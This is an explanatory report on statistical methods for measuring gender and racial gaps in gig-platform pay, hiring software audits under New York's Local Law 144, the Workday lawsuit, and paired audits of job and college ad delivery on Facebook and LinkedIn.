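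Freelancers with more valuable skills also ask for more. Suppose, among people of the same gender, a difference of 1 in S goes with a difference of 1 in A, while a difference of 1 in A goes with a difference of 0.5 in S. If the analyst adds skills first, their coefficient also includes the effect of the missing asking wage and becomes 0.20 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.70. Skills then appear to explain 0.70 × 0.30 = 21 points, which leaves 5 for the asking wage. If the analyst adds the asking wage first, its coefficient is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.60, so it appears to explain 0.60 × 0.40 = 24 points, which leaves 2 for skills.

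Gelbach's method takes the coefficients from the full regression only. The analyst then regresses each control on gender alone, which gives the differences of −0.30 and −0.40, and multiplies each difference by the matching coefficient:

skills: 0.20 × (−0.30) = −0.06

asking wage: 0.50 × (−0.40) = −0.20

| | Skills first | Asking wage first | Gelbach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points credited to skills | 21 | 2 | 6 |
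| Points credited to asking wage | 5 | 24 | 20 |
| Total explained | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Gelbach's method applies the omitted-variable formula to several factors at once. It uses one full regression and a separate regression of each factor on gender, so the results don't depend on the order in which the analyst adds the factors. *How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for the statistics package PyFixest, shows how order can affect results in American survey data with a raw gender gap of 47.4 log points. Adding ethnicity first closes the gap by 3.8 points, while adding it last closes it by 2.2. Gelbach's method attributes 2.3 points to ethnicity.

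The averages published by Teutloff and colleagues are enough to repeat the main steps of their calculation for the platform. Women's asking wages were 0.361 lower on the logarithmic scale, and the coefficient in the full regression was 0.497, which gives 17.9 points. The same calculation gives 6.5 points for the expected pay of the projects they applied for (0.259 × 0.250) and 3.1 points for skills (0.283 × 0.110). These are 53%, 19% and 9% of the 33.7 points explained, close to the researchers' own figures. They put all the application variables together at 85% in their breakdown and "up to 90%" in their summary.

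Gelbach's method removes the arbitrary order but does not show which factor causes which. In the invented example, suppose that better skills lead people to ask for more. Women's lower skill value then accounts for 6 points of the gap directly and another 0.50 × 1 × 0.30 = 15 points through lower asking wages. Adding skills first gives this total of 21 points, which in that case is the better measure of how much skills matter. Something similar may be happening on the platform, where the coefficient on skill value falls from 0.683 to 0.110 when the application variables are added. Teutloff and colleagues acknowledge that, without those variables, the same decomposition would assign most of the gap to human capital.

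### Why an explained gap can still be discrimination

Asking wages and applications are mediators if being a woman affects what a freelancer asks for and which jobs she applies to. For example, clients might be willing to pay a male developer $50 an hour and an equally good female developer $40 for the same work. If both have learned this from experience, he asks for $50, she asks for $40, and each gets that rate. A regression of pay on gender and asking wage would then attribute the entire gap to the asking wage and none of it to gender, even though clients' discrimination is the only cause.

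Now suppose that clients would pay either developer $50, but she asks for $40 because she prefers steady work to the highest rate. The asking wages and pay are the same as before, so the regression gives the same result. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know what would have happened had she asked for $50.

Teutloff and colleagues recognise part of this problem and do not control for project category in their main analysis, because it may itself be a result of gender, which would make it a "bad control". But they argue that application behaviour is not a bad control, since applications come before wages on the path from gender to pay. This argument fails because any mediator comes before the outcome, as does the choice of project category. They also accept that norms and discrimination may shape applications. Holding applications constant is appropriate for testing whether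 clients pay men and women differently for the same request, but not for testing whether discrimination lowers women's pay.

Even for the narrower question, controlling for a mediator can hide unfair treatment, as with the exceptionally good female developers in the first section. This can happen when unrecorded factors affect both the mediator and the outcome, a problem that the lecture notes *QTM 385* describe even in randomised experiments. On the platform, one such factor might be ability that the skill tags do not capture. If women usually ask for less than men of the same ability, a woman who asks for $70 is likely to be more able than a man who asks for $70, so paying them equally would underpay her.

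Many of the asking wages also come from after the work they are supposed to explain, because the researchers collected profiles in 2020 and 2022, while the projects date from 2015 to 2021. A woman whose clients kept bargaining her down might have lowered her advertised rate, and her asking wage would then partly reflect past pay. Teutloff and colleagues treat outdated profiles as random error, and they found that 56% of freelancers had the same asking wage in both collections. They also repeated the analysis for people who had completed at most three projects, whose profiles had had less time to change, and again found a gap of 1.8 points. This reduces the worry about outdated profiles but does not address discrimination that women expected before they joined.

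The wage regressions include only people whom a client hired. If some clients turned down women who asked for the same rates as men, those rates would be missing from the sample, and the lower rates of the women who were hired would look like their own choice.

### "No employer discrimination"

An earlier abstract of *Skills, job application behavior and the gender wage gap* made a much stronger claim: "Our findings indicate no employer discrimination based on gender." In the 2025 version, the researchers write that their data "does not enable causal analysis". They list employer discrimination among the factors they may have omitted, since women who expect lower pay in some kinds of project may avoid applying for them. They therefore call their estimate of the share of the gap due to application strategy an upper bound.

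The press release from ZEW, the German research institute where Stenzhorn works, is closer to the earlier abstract. *Why Women Earn Less in the Gig Economy* attributes the gap to differences in how men and women act on the platform and rules out discrimination by clients, though it also uses the weaker phrase "no evidence of gender-based discrimination". That phrase is defensible for one kind of discrimination, in which a client pays a woman less than a man who asked for the same rate and applies for similar projects. But freelancers on this platform propose their own rates when they apply, so clients have fairly little opportunity to discriminate in that way. They have more opportunity when deciding whom to hire at which rate.

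The hiring data favour the researchers' view that men and women use the platform differently. Women won 38% of the projects they applied for and men 36%, and women were still 1.3 percentage points ahead after all the controls. If clients disliked hiring women, we would expect women to win a smaller share than men. Women's projects were also longer, averaging 37 hours compared with 29, although the median was about 8 hours for both. Multiplying average pay by average length gives roughly $1,140 per project for women and $1,200 for men, a much smaller gap than the one in hourly pay.

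The difference in project length between women and men was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the length of the projects people applied for, so women seem to have worked on longer projects because they applied for them. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that women depend more on the platform for a steady income, while men more often use it to supplement other earnings and can wait for a high rate. They also found that an additional project or year of experience raised men's and women's pay about equally, which counts against the idea that clients reward men's experience more.

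This account is plausible and may well be most of the truth. The hiring evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers could see only the rate on a freelancer's profile, not the bid on each project. If women bid below their advertised rates more often than men did, they could win more projects even from clients who would prefer a man at the same price. The researchers' account is also largely about marriage, children and jobs outside the platform, but they had no data on these. And a woman might depend on platform income because employers elsewhere treated her worse, in which case the steady-income explanation would include earlier discrimination.

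### Bids and applications respond to the platform

If men and women used different bidding strategies because of fixed preferences, a change in the website's design should not alter the difference. Gomez-Herrera and Mueller-Langer (2024) tested this in *Does Information Disclosure Affect the Gender Gap in Bidding Behavior?*, using a change in what a large platform showed its workers. When workers could see a client's budget as well as the level of experience the client wanted, women bid lower than men. The researchers found no robust evidence that women's lack of confidence in their skills widened the gap.

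Monitoring also affects the gap. In *Gender Wage Gap in Online Gig Economy and Gender Differences in Job Preferences*, Liang, Hong and colleagues studied a platform as it introduced a worker-monitoring system, and found that women were less willing than men to bid for monitored jobs. They then ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk to measure how much pay people would give up to avoid monitoring. Women would give up more, and the difference was large enough to account for 44% of the gender pay gap they had observed.

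Teutloff and colleagues studied hourly projects, where clients can log keystrokes and see regular screenshots. The platform also had 127,463 fixed-price projects in the same period, which don't allow this monitoring. If women who dislike surveillance had avoided hourly work, the sample would be unrepresentative of women on the platform. Women made up 50.6% of the workers on hourly projects and 50.7% on fixed-price ones, so there is no sign of this in their overall share, though the two groups of women could still differ.

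The researchers also did not know which projects the platform had shown each freelancer. A woman cannot apply for a project she never sees, and some job boards recommend different vacancies to men and women, as a later section on Chinese sites describes.

### Pay gaps on Upwork, Uber and PeoplePerHour

Three other studies of online work found gaps of very different sizes, partly because they measured different kinds of pay. Foong, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Women (Still) Ask For Less*, collected the public profiles of 48,019 American freelancers on Upwork in December 2017. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied the earnings of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Gomez-Herrera and Mueller-Langer (2019), in *Is There a Gender Wage Gap in Online Labor Markets?*, used 257,111 projects and more than 2.5 million bids from PeoplePerHour, a European freelancing site.

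| Platform | Outcome | Women's shortfall before these controls | Controls | Women's shortfall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed freelancing platform | Hourly pay received | 30% | Education, skill value, applications, asking wage | 1.8% |
| Upwork | Hourly rate asked for | 26% (medians) | Job category, experience, education | $6.28 an hour |
| Uber | Hourly earnings | About 7% | Experience, where people drive, speed | About zero |
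| PeoplePerHour | Pay per project | 4% | Workers' bids | 0.3% |

The Upwork study by Foong and colleagues is the most useful comparison because its outcome, the asking rate, is the strongest control in the study by Teutloff and colleagues. Asking rates differed by $6.28 between men and women with similar experience, education and job categories. Controlling for the asking rate can therefore make a pay gap vanish on one platform while a similar gap in asking rates remains unexplained on another. Foong and colleagues did not have the detailed skill tags, so differences in skills within a job category may account for some of the $6.28. They also found that women had worked more hours than men (a median of 48.8 compared with 32.5) and that total earnings were roughly equal, though they estimated earnings from advertised rates, not actual payments.

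On PeoplePerHour, women bid less than men and won more often, which gave them higher expected revenue overall. The researchers used ordinary regression and a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of being in the data, here by winning a contract, and uses it to correct the pay estimates for selection. The model does not account for the possibility that women bid less because they expect discrimination. Once the regression included bids, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, as it nearly was in the study by Teutloff and colleagues.

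Uber sets its drivers' rates, so there is no asking wage to control for. Cook and colleagues attributed the whole gender pay gap among drivers to men's greater experience on the platform, to where people drove and to how fast. They found no sign that customer discrimination contributed. Their evidence on this is stronger than the evidence from freelancing sites, since neither customers nor drivers can bargain over the fare. But where people drove depended mostly on where they lived and, to a lesser extent, on safety. If a woman avoids a profitable area at night because she feels unsafe there, her lower earnings count as explained. Whether to call that a preference or a disadvantage of being a woman is the same question that arises with asking wages.

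## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Teutloff and colleagues needed thousands of skill tags and a month of each freelancer's applications to explain one pay gap, and economists can still argue about whether their controls belonged in the regression. A regulator can't repeat that analysis for every employer. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses a much simpler check. It requires employers who use hiring software to have an outside auditor compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race, without controls.

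### What the auditor calculates

The law applies to software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out these conditions in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. Enforcement began in July 2023.

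For software that picks candidates, the auditor makes two calculations for each group:

selection rate = people selected / people who applied

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the rule's example, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for each race or ethnicity and for combinations such as Black women.

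When software scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, which can miss a gap at the top. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer who interviews the top ten will meet no women. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the calculations the city had proposed for such software, used theoretical examples to argue that the calculations underestimate bias.

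Audits normally use historical data, meaning records of the software's use on real applicants. Auditors may use invented test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. Employers can pool their records, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, adds that they need not be hiring for the same type of position. Auditors may not guess an applicant's sex or race. They leave out people whose sex or race is unknown and report how many there were.

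The law covers only employees seeking promotion and people who have applied for a specific position. An employer who uses software to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply doesn't need an audit, so the search results on a site like TaskRabbit would generally fall outside the law.

### A ratio of 0.47 without bias and 0.98 with it

New York's rule does not set a passing impact ratio, but American regulators customarily use the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies issued in 1978.

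In the invented marketplace from the first section, the impact ratio for women is 16/34 = 0.47, far below that threshold, even though the algorithm ignores gender.

A significance test would not catch the mistake. The usual test divides the gap by the scatter one would expect from luck:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 counts as significant. For the marketplace, z is 0.18/0.0194 = 9.3, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though differences in occupation could still explain it.

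The ratio can also fail in the other direction. Suppose men split evenly between the two jobs, 800 of the 1,000 women are developers, and the algorithm now cuts women's chances by a quarter in each job.

| | Men | Men shortlisted | Women | Women shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 500 | 200 (40%) | 800 | 240 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Translators | 500 | 50 (10%) | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 0.75 |
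| Total | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 255 (25.5%) | 1.02 |

Women now have the highest selection rate overall, so the published audit would give them a ratio of 1.00 and men 0.98. A reader would conclude that the software treats the sexes alike, or slightly favours women.

Reporting each job separately would correct both errors, but it leaves fewer people in each comparison. In the second example, z is 3.7 for developers and 1.0 for translators, because just 15 women translators made the shortlist. An auditor who required statistical significance would find bias in one job and miss the same bias in the other.

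Ratios for small groups are unstable even in the pooled tables. In the rule's first example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does.

### Pooled and separate results for real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking, and a separate model for each type of job decided whether to recommend them. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90,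 which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant after correcting for multiple tests. Of 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

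They explain the difference the same way as in the second example above. If software recommended only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs, the pooled rates could still match. They also point out that the federal guidelines apply job by job, so a pooled ratio is at best an incomplete use of the standard New York took it from. DCWP's guidance does not address the choice between pooled and job-by-job ratios.

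Calculating the ratio for each position accounts for differences in where people apply, but not for differences among applicants to the same position. The researchers did not test whether the games predict success at work, so the results show unequal outcomes but not that race caused them. More than 60% of applicants had not reported belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study, and positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race were excluded, so the study probably undercounts affected positions.

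The Barcelona employment agency from the first section had the same pattern for gender. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies a ratio of about 0.93. But in full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76, while in part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because the agency's staff choose which vacancies to match people with. This argument goes too far, because staff base their choices on what candidates put in their profiles, and the audit had no data on experience.

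### The case for a simple ratio

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the impact ratio can be calculated without "true labels", meaning without knowing who would have been good at the job. An employer never learns that about the people it rejects, so most other measures of fairness can't be calculated for software in daily use.

The ratio is also hard to manipulate through the choice of control variables. If employers chose the controls, they could shrink the measured gap, much as the added variables did in the pay study.

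But New York's rule lets employers choose between using their own data and pooling it with other employers' data. Suppose an employer's software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.60. The employer pools its records with those of nine others of the same size, whose software selects 50% of both men and women. The pooled rate for women is 48%, and the employer can publish a ratio of 0.96. The rule allows this even when the employer has years of its own data, provided it contributes them to the pool.

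The best argument for the raw ratio comes from the law behind it. American law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. In a disparate-treatment case, such as *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the plaintiff has to show that the employer acted because of the person's sex or race. In a disparate-impact case, such as *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the plaintiff has to show that a particular practice excludes one group much more than another, even if the employer applies it to everyone alike. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people.

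Suppose software ranks developers by years of experience, and women applicants have fewer years than men. The software ignores gender, so a regression that controlled for experience would give a gender coefficient of zero. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff does not have to prove that gender caused any decision, and the employer must still show that years of experience predict good work. Confounders and mediators become relevant at this second step, where the burden falls on the employer, which has the records.

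So a low ratio is a reason to ask for an explanation. The New York City code adopts this idea by requiring the audit to test a tool's "disparate impact", but it doesn't require employers to explain a low ratio. According to DCWP's answers, the law requires no specific action whatever the results. An employer with a ratio of 0.47 may publish it and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

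Bommasani and colleagues note that President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 2025 put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny in the United States and that the order's effect on policy is unclear. An executive order does not repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue.

### Few audits and little enforcement

Galdón-Clavell reports that Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits on the websites of only 5%. Nearly all of those audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is another case of selection, because employers decide for themselves whether their software does enough of the screening to fall under the law, and one with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The published ratios may therefore be a poor guide to hiring software in general. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), whom Galdón-Clavell also cites, examined 116 public audits and called them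 "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department received only two complaints in the whole period (Hoodline, 2026).

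Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned issues such as the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had already published something, so the review could not measure how many employers were ignoring the law.

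DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its commissioner had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. By May 2026 a council member had introduced a bill for a city office that would take complaints and recommend enforcement.

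### The lawsuit against Workday

The best-known legal test of hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action that job applicants brought in 2023 against a company whose software screens candidates for many large employers. They allege that the software disproportionately rejects people because of race, age and disability. HR Dive reports that, as part of the disability claim, the plaintiffs say the software used proxies such as career gaps and medical leave, which are "commonly correlated" with illnesses such as cancer. If so, a career gap is a mediator between illness and rejection, and the software could disadvantage sick people without any record of their health.

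On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, mostly denied Workday's request to dismiss the plaintiffs' latest amendments. She rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination law does not protect out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that it was enough at this stage for the plaintiffs to allege that Workday designs and runs the software from California.

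Judge Lin had also ruled that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs will also have to make their statistical case without Workday's own bias tests. According to the same lawyers' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge held in May that attorney-client privilege protects the data. If the plaintiffs compare rejection rates across all of Workday's customers, they will face the pooling problem, because older and younger people may apply to different employers for different jobs. Comparing rates within each job would avoid that problem but leave smaller samples.

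## Paired job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn

New York's audits begin with people who have already applied for a job. Advertising software affects hiring earlier by determining who sees the vacancy. Outside researchers cannot inspect that software, but they can buy advertisements like any other customer and check who received them.

### How an advertisement finds its audience

An advertiser chooses a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as reaching many people or getting people to apply. Each time someone in a target audience opens the site, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that picks the winner on platforms owned by Meta, such as Facebook:

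total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. Meta's software calculates both scores and usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a job advertisement has a bid of $10 and a quality score worth $0.05, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. The advertisement is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = $0.25 for a man and $0.20 for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.22 for everyone, the job advertisement wins the auction for every man and loses it for every woman. In practice, predictions vary from person to person, so audiences are less skewed, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still greatly affect who sees the advertisement.

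An audience can also be mostly male even when the software predicts the same click rate for both sexes. More men than women may be online that day. Clothes shops may bid more for women, so that the highest competing bid is $0.28 for a woman and $0.22 for a man. An advertiser who pays for applications will also reach more men if men apply more often. If the software looks for qualified people, an advertisement for electricians will reach mostly men because most electricians are men.

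Marketers have a similar problem when they test two advertisements against each other. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that the prediction software helps choose each advertisement's audience, so the two may reach different kinds of people.

### Two experiments from 2019

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker reported a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. They aimed it at men and women alike, but more men saw it. They could not separate the effect of the delivery software from the effect of the market, where women may cost more to reach.

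In the same year, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through Optimization*. They ran several advertisements at the same time to the same balanced audience, so that rival bids and the mix of people online affected all of them. Facebook still delivered advertisements for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences skewed by gender and race. The design ruled out market effects as the explanation, but not differences in qualifications. If more of the men than the women in the audience had worked in forestry, Facebook could say that it was finding suitable lumberjacks.

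### Same requirements, different staff

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested that explanation with pairs of employers that offered the same kind of job, with similar requirements, but employed different shares of women. One pair was Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service, which both wanted drivers. A platform that chooses whom to show the advertisements to only by qualifications should show both to the same mix of men and women, because a person who can do one job can do the other. A platform whose predictions reflect who has held these jobs in the past should show the Instacart advertisement to more women.

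The team also paired advertisements in the same way for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales associates at a car dealer and a jeweller. All the advertisements linked to real vacancies and used neutral images, such as company logos. The advertisements in each pair ran at the same time for up to a day, with a budget of $50 each. The team repeated each test on three audiences.

An invented example shows how the pairing removes the effects of the market. Suppose 55 men and 45 women who could work as drivers are online, and other advertisers outbid both employers for 15 of the women. That leaves 55 men and 30 women, so women should make up about 35% of each audience. If women instead make up 30% of the Domino's audience and 42% of the Instacart audience, neither the time of day nor the rival bids can explain the 12-point gap, because both were the same for the two advertisements.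 Rival bids can still affect the gap's size. In the auction example above, if the best rival had been worth only $0.10, the job advertisement would have reached everyone, hiding the difference in predictions.

### Inferring gender from a county

Facebook reports how many men and women saw an advertisement, but LinkedIn reports only viewers' locations. The team therefore built its audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's name, county and gender. They uploaded only men from half the counties and only women from the other half, then counted any viewer LinkedIn reported in a men's county as a man. They swapped the halves in some audiences. Each upload had 790,000 to 955,000 names, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of them to accounts.

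The team then compared the share of women in the two audiences, using the same significance test as in the New York examples. In one LinkedIn run, the Domino's advertisement had 241 views from men and 233 from women (49.2% women), and the Instacart advertisement had 194 from men and 232 from women (54.5%). The gap is 5.3 points, and its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance, is 3.3 points. This gives z = 5.3/3.3 = 1.6, which is below the threshold of 1.96.

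The table gives the number of runs, out of three, with a significant gap. "Conversions" means the team asked the platform for people likely to apply or click, and "reach" means it asked for as many people as possible.

| Job and employers | Women on staff | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: Domino's, Instacart | 2%, over 50% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
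| Software engineer: Nvidia, Netflix | 14–19%, 35% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate: Leith Automotive, Reeds Jewelers | 18%, 62% (whole industry) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the Facebook conversion runs, the ad for the employer with more women on its staff always reached a larger share of women. The staffing figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a British report, though the vacancy was in North Carolina.

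On LinkedIn, only one result was significant, and only barely, with a Z of about 2.15. With nine tests at the 5% level, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁹). The paper also contradicts itself about this run, calling the direction of the gap surprising but describing it as more women for the jeweller, which the team had predicted.

But these results do not establish that LinkedIn's delivery is even-handed. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the test would usually miss a true gap of 5 points. LinkedIn also hides a viewer's county when two or fewer viewers are in that county, which removed 31% to 44% of views in the runs with published counts.

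Errors in inferring gender make gaps harder to detect as well. The team matched people on LinkedIn by first and last name only, so a man from the list could be matched to a namesake in one of the women's counties and counted as a woman. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, show that such errors make audits underestimate skew, and propose a correction. If the error rates are the same for both advertisements,

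measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of men mislabelled − share of women mislabelled)

If 10% of each gender were mislabelled, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8. Facebook's own gender reports avoid this problem, so part of the difference between the two platforms may come from how the team measured gender.

### Qualification as a legal defence

Title VII, the main American law against employment discrimination, forbids job advertisements that state a preference for one sex, except where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job requires a man or a woman. Imana and colleagues expected platforms to defend skewed delivery by saying it reflects who is qualified. The exception is too narrow for that defense, and a platform would do better to argue, as employers do in disparate-impact cases, that its practice is related to the job. The paired test weakens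 either argument, since delivering pizza and delivering groceries take much the same skills.

It is unclear whether Title VII applies to advertising platforms. They might also claim protection under Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them.

A platform could also blame the advertiser for choosing an objective that favours one sex. The reach runs tested this, because the advertiser asked for as many people as possible rather than for people likely to click. The gaps were smaller but still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. So the advertiser's choice can add to the skew, but Facebook's software produced some of it without that choice.

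### What the pairing cannot separate

The design requires the same people to be qualified for both jobs, but it does not require men and women to be equally qualified. If 70% of the licensed drivers online are men, men should make up 70% of the audience for both advertisements. The design works best for driving jobs. Selling cars and selling jewellery may have similar formal requirements, but they draw on different knowledge, and a manager might prefer applicants who already have it.

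The pairing does not hold interest constant, and interest is a mediator, like the choice of department at Berkeley. Women may be more likely to click on the Instacart advertisement because they know other women who work there, or because they would rather shop for groceries than deliver pizza at night. If so, the software is predicting clicks correctly, but Imana and colleagues still count the result as platform-induced discrimination because interest is not a qualification. Being right on average makes little difference to a woman who would have liked the pizza job but never saw it advertised.

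Domino's and Instacart differ not only in their staff but also in their brands, customers and past advertising, any of which could affect the predictions. Repeating a test on three audiences does not remove these differences, because the companies stay the same. The large Z-scores for Facebook (11 or more for the sales jobs) show that the gaps were not due to chance in who saw the advertisements, but the study has only three pairs of employers. If something other than staffing set the direction of each gap at random, all three would match the predicted direction one time in eight.

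The test also counts repeated views as separate people. If everyone saw an advertisement twice, the true sample would be half as large, and Z should be divided by √2. A score of 11 would fall to 7.8 and remain significant, but LinkedIn's 2.15 would fall to 1.5 and no longer be significant.

A larger limitation is that the comparison cannot detect skew common to both advertisements. Suppose the software treats all driving jobs as men's work and shows both advertisements to audiences that are 80% male, although half the qualified people online are women. The audit would find no skew because the two audiences have the same share of men. Ali and colleagues' comparison of very different jobs could detect this kind of skew but could not rule out differences in qualifications as the cause.

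Even a significant gap does not measure the effect of a person's gender. The software may have used gender, or it may have used the pages people follow and the links they click, which are correlated with gender. To measure that effect, a researcher has to keep the jobs the same and compare profiles that differ only in gender, as the audits in the next section do.

### Colleges and political parties

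The same team later applied the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), pairing advertisements for for-profit colleges with advertisements for public universities. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and studies have linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults. The team chose colleges that admit about half of their applicants or more and offer online degrees, so that neither grades nor distance would matter much.

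With neutral images, Meta showed the for-profit college's advertisement to an audience with a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the gap was significant in five. With images from the colleges' own advertising, which often showed Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones, the gaps grew, in one pair from 7 points to 11. The team then tested three private universities with past legal trouble over marketing or recruitment. In one comparison, Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University and 44% for Colorado State.

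Across the two studies, all nine pairs had a gap in the predicted direction. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of this would be 1 in 512, although six of the pairs share three public universities and so are not fully independent. This removes much of the concern about having only three pairs of employers. It does not rule out interest or familiarity as explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing colleges by the race of their students may introduce new confounders, such as family ties to former students.

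Pairing also requires researchers to place the advertisements themselves. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, instead studied more than 110,000 advertisements that parties and candidates ran before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Men were more likely than women to see advertisements from populist and far-right parties, even after controls for content, targeting and competition. The study covers 25 countries and more than 7 billion views, a scale researchers could not afford in a paired audit. But its results, like those of the TaskRabbit regressions, depend on how well the controls account for confounding.

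### Meta's system for evening out delivery

The US Justice Department sued Meta over discriminatory delivery of housing advertisements, and in 2022 the company agreed to change its software. Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for housing in January 2023 and, according to its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), extended it to employment and credit that October.

The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. For each group, the "eligible ratio" is its share of all the advertisements that the target audience saw in the past 30 days, and the "delivery ratio" is its share of the views of this advertisement. Meta's "variance", which is not the statistical quantity of that name, is

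variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5 but delivery is 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The software then raises or lowers bids to bring the delivery ratios closer to the eligible ratios. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a gender variance of 10% or less, and 81% must have a race variance that low. Because each advertisement has its own benchmark, the system can also correct skew that two paired advertisements share, but it does not account for qualifications.

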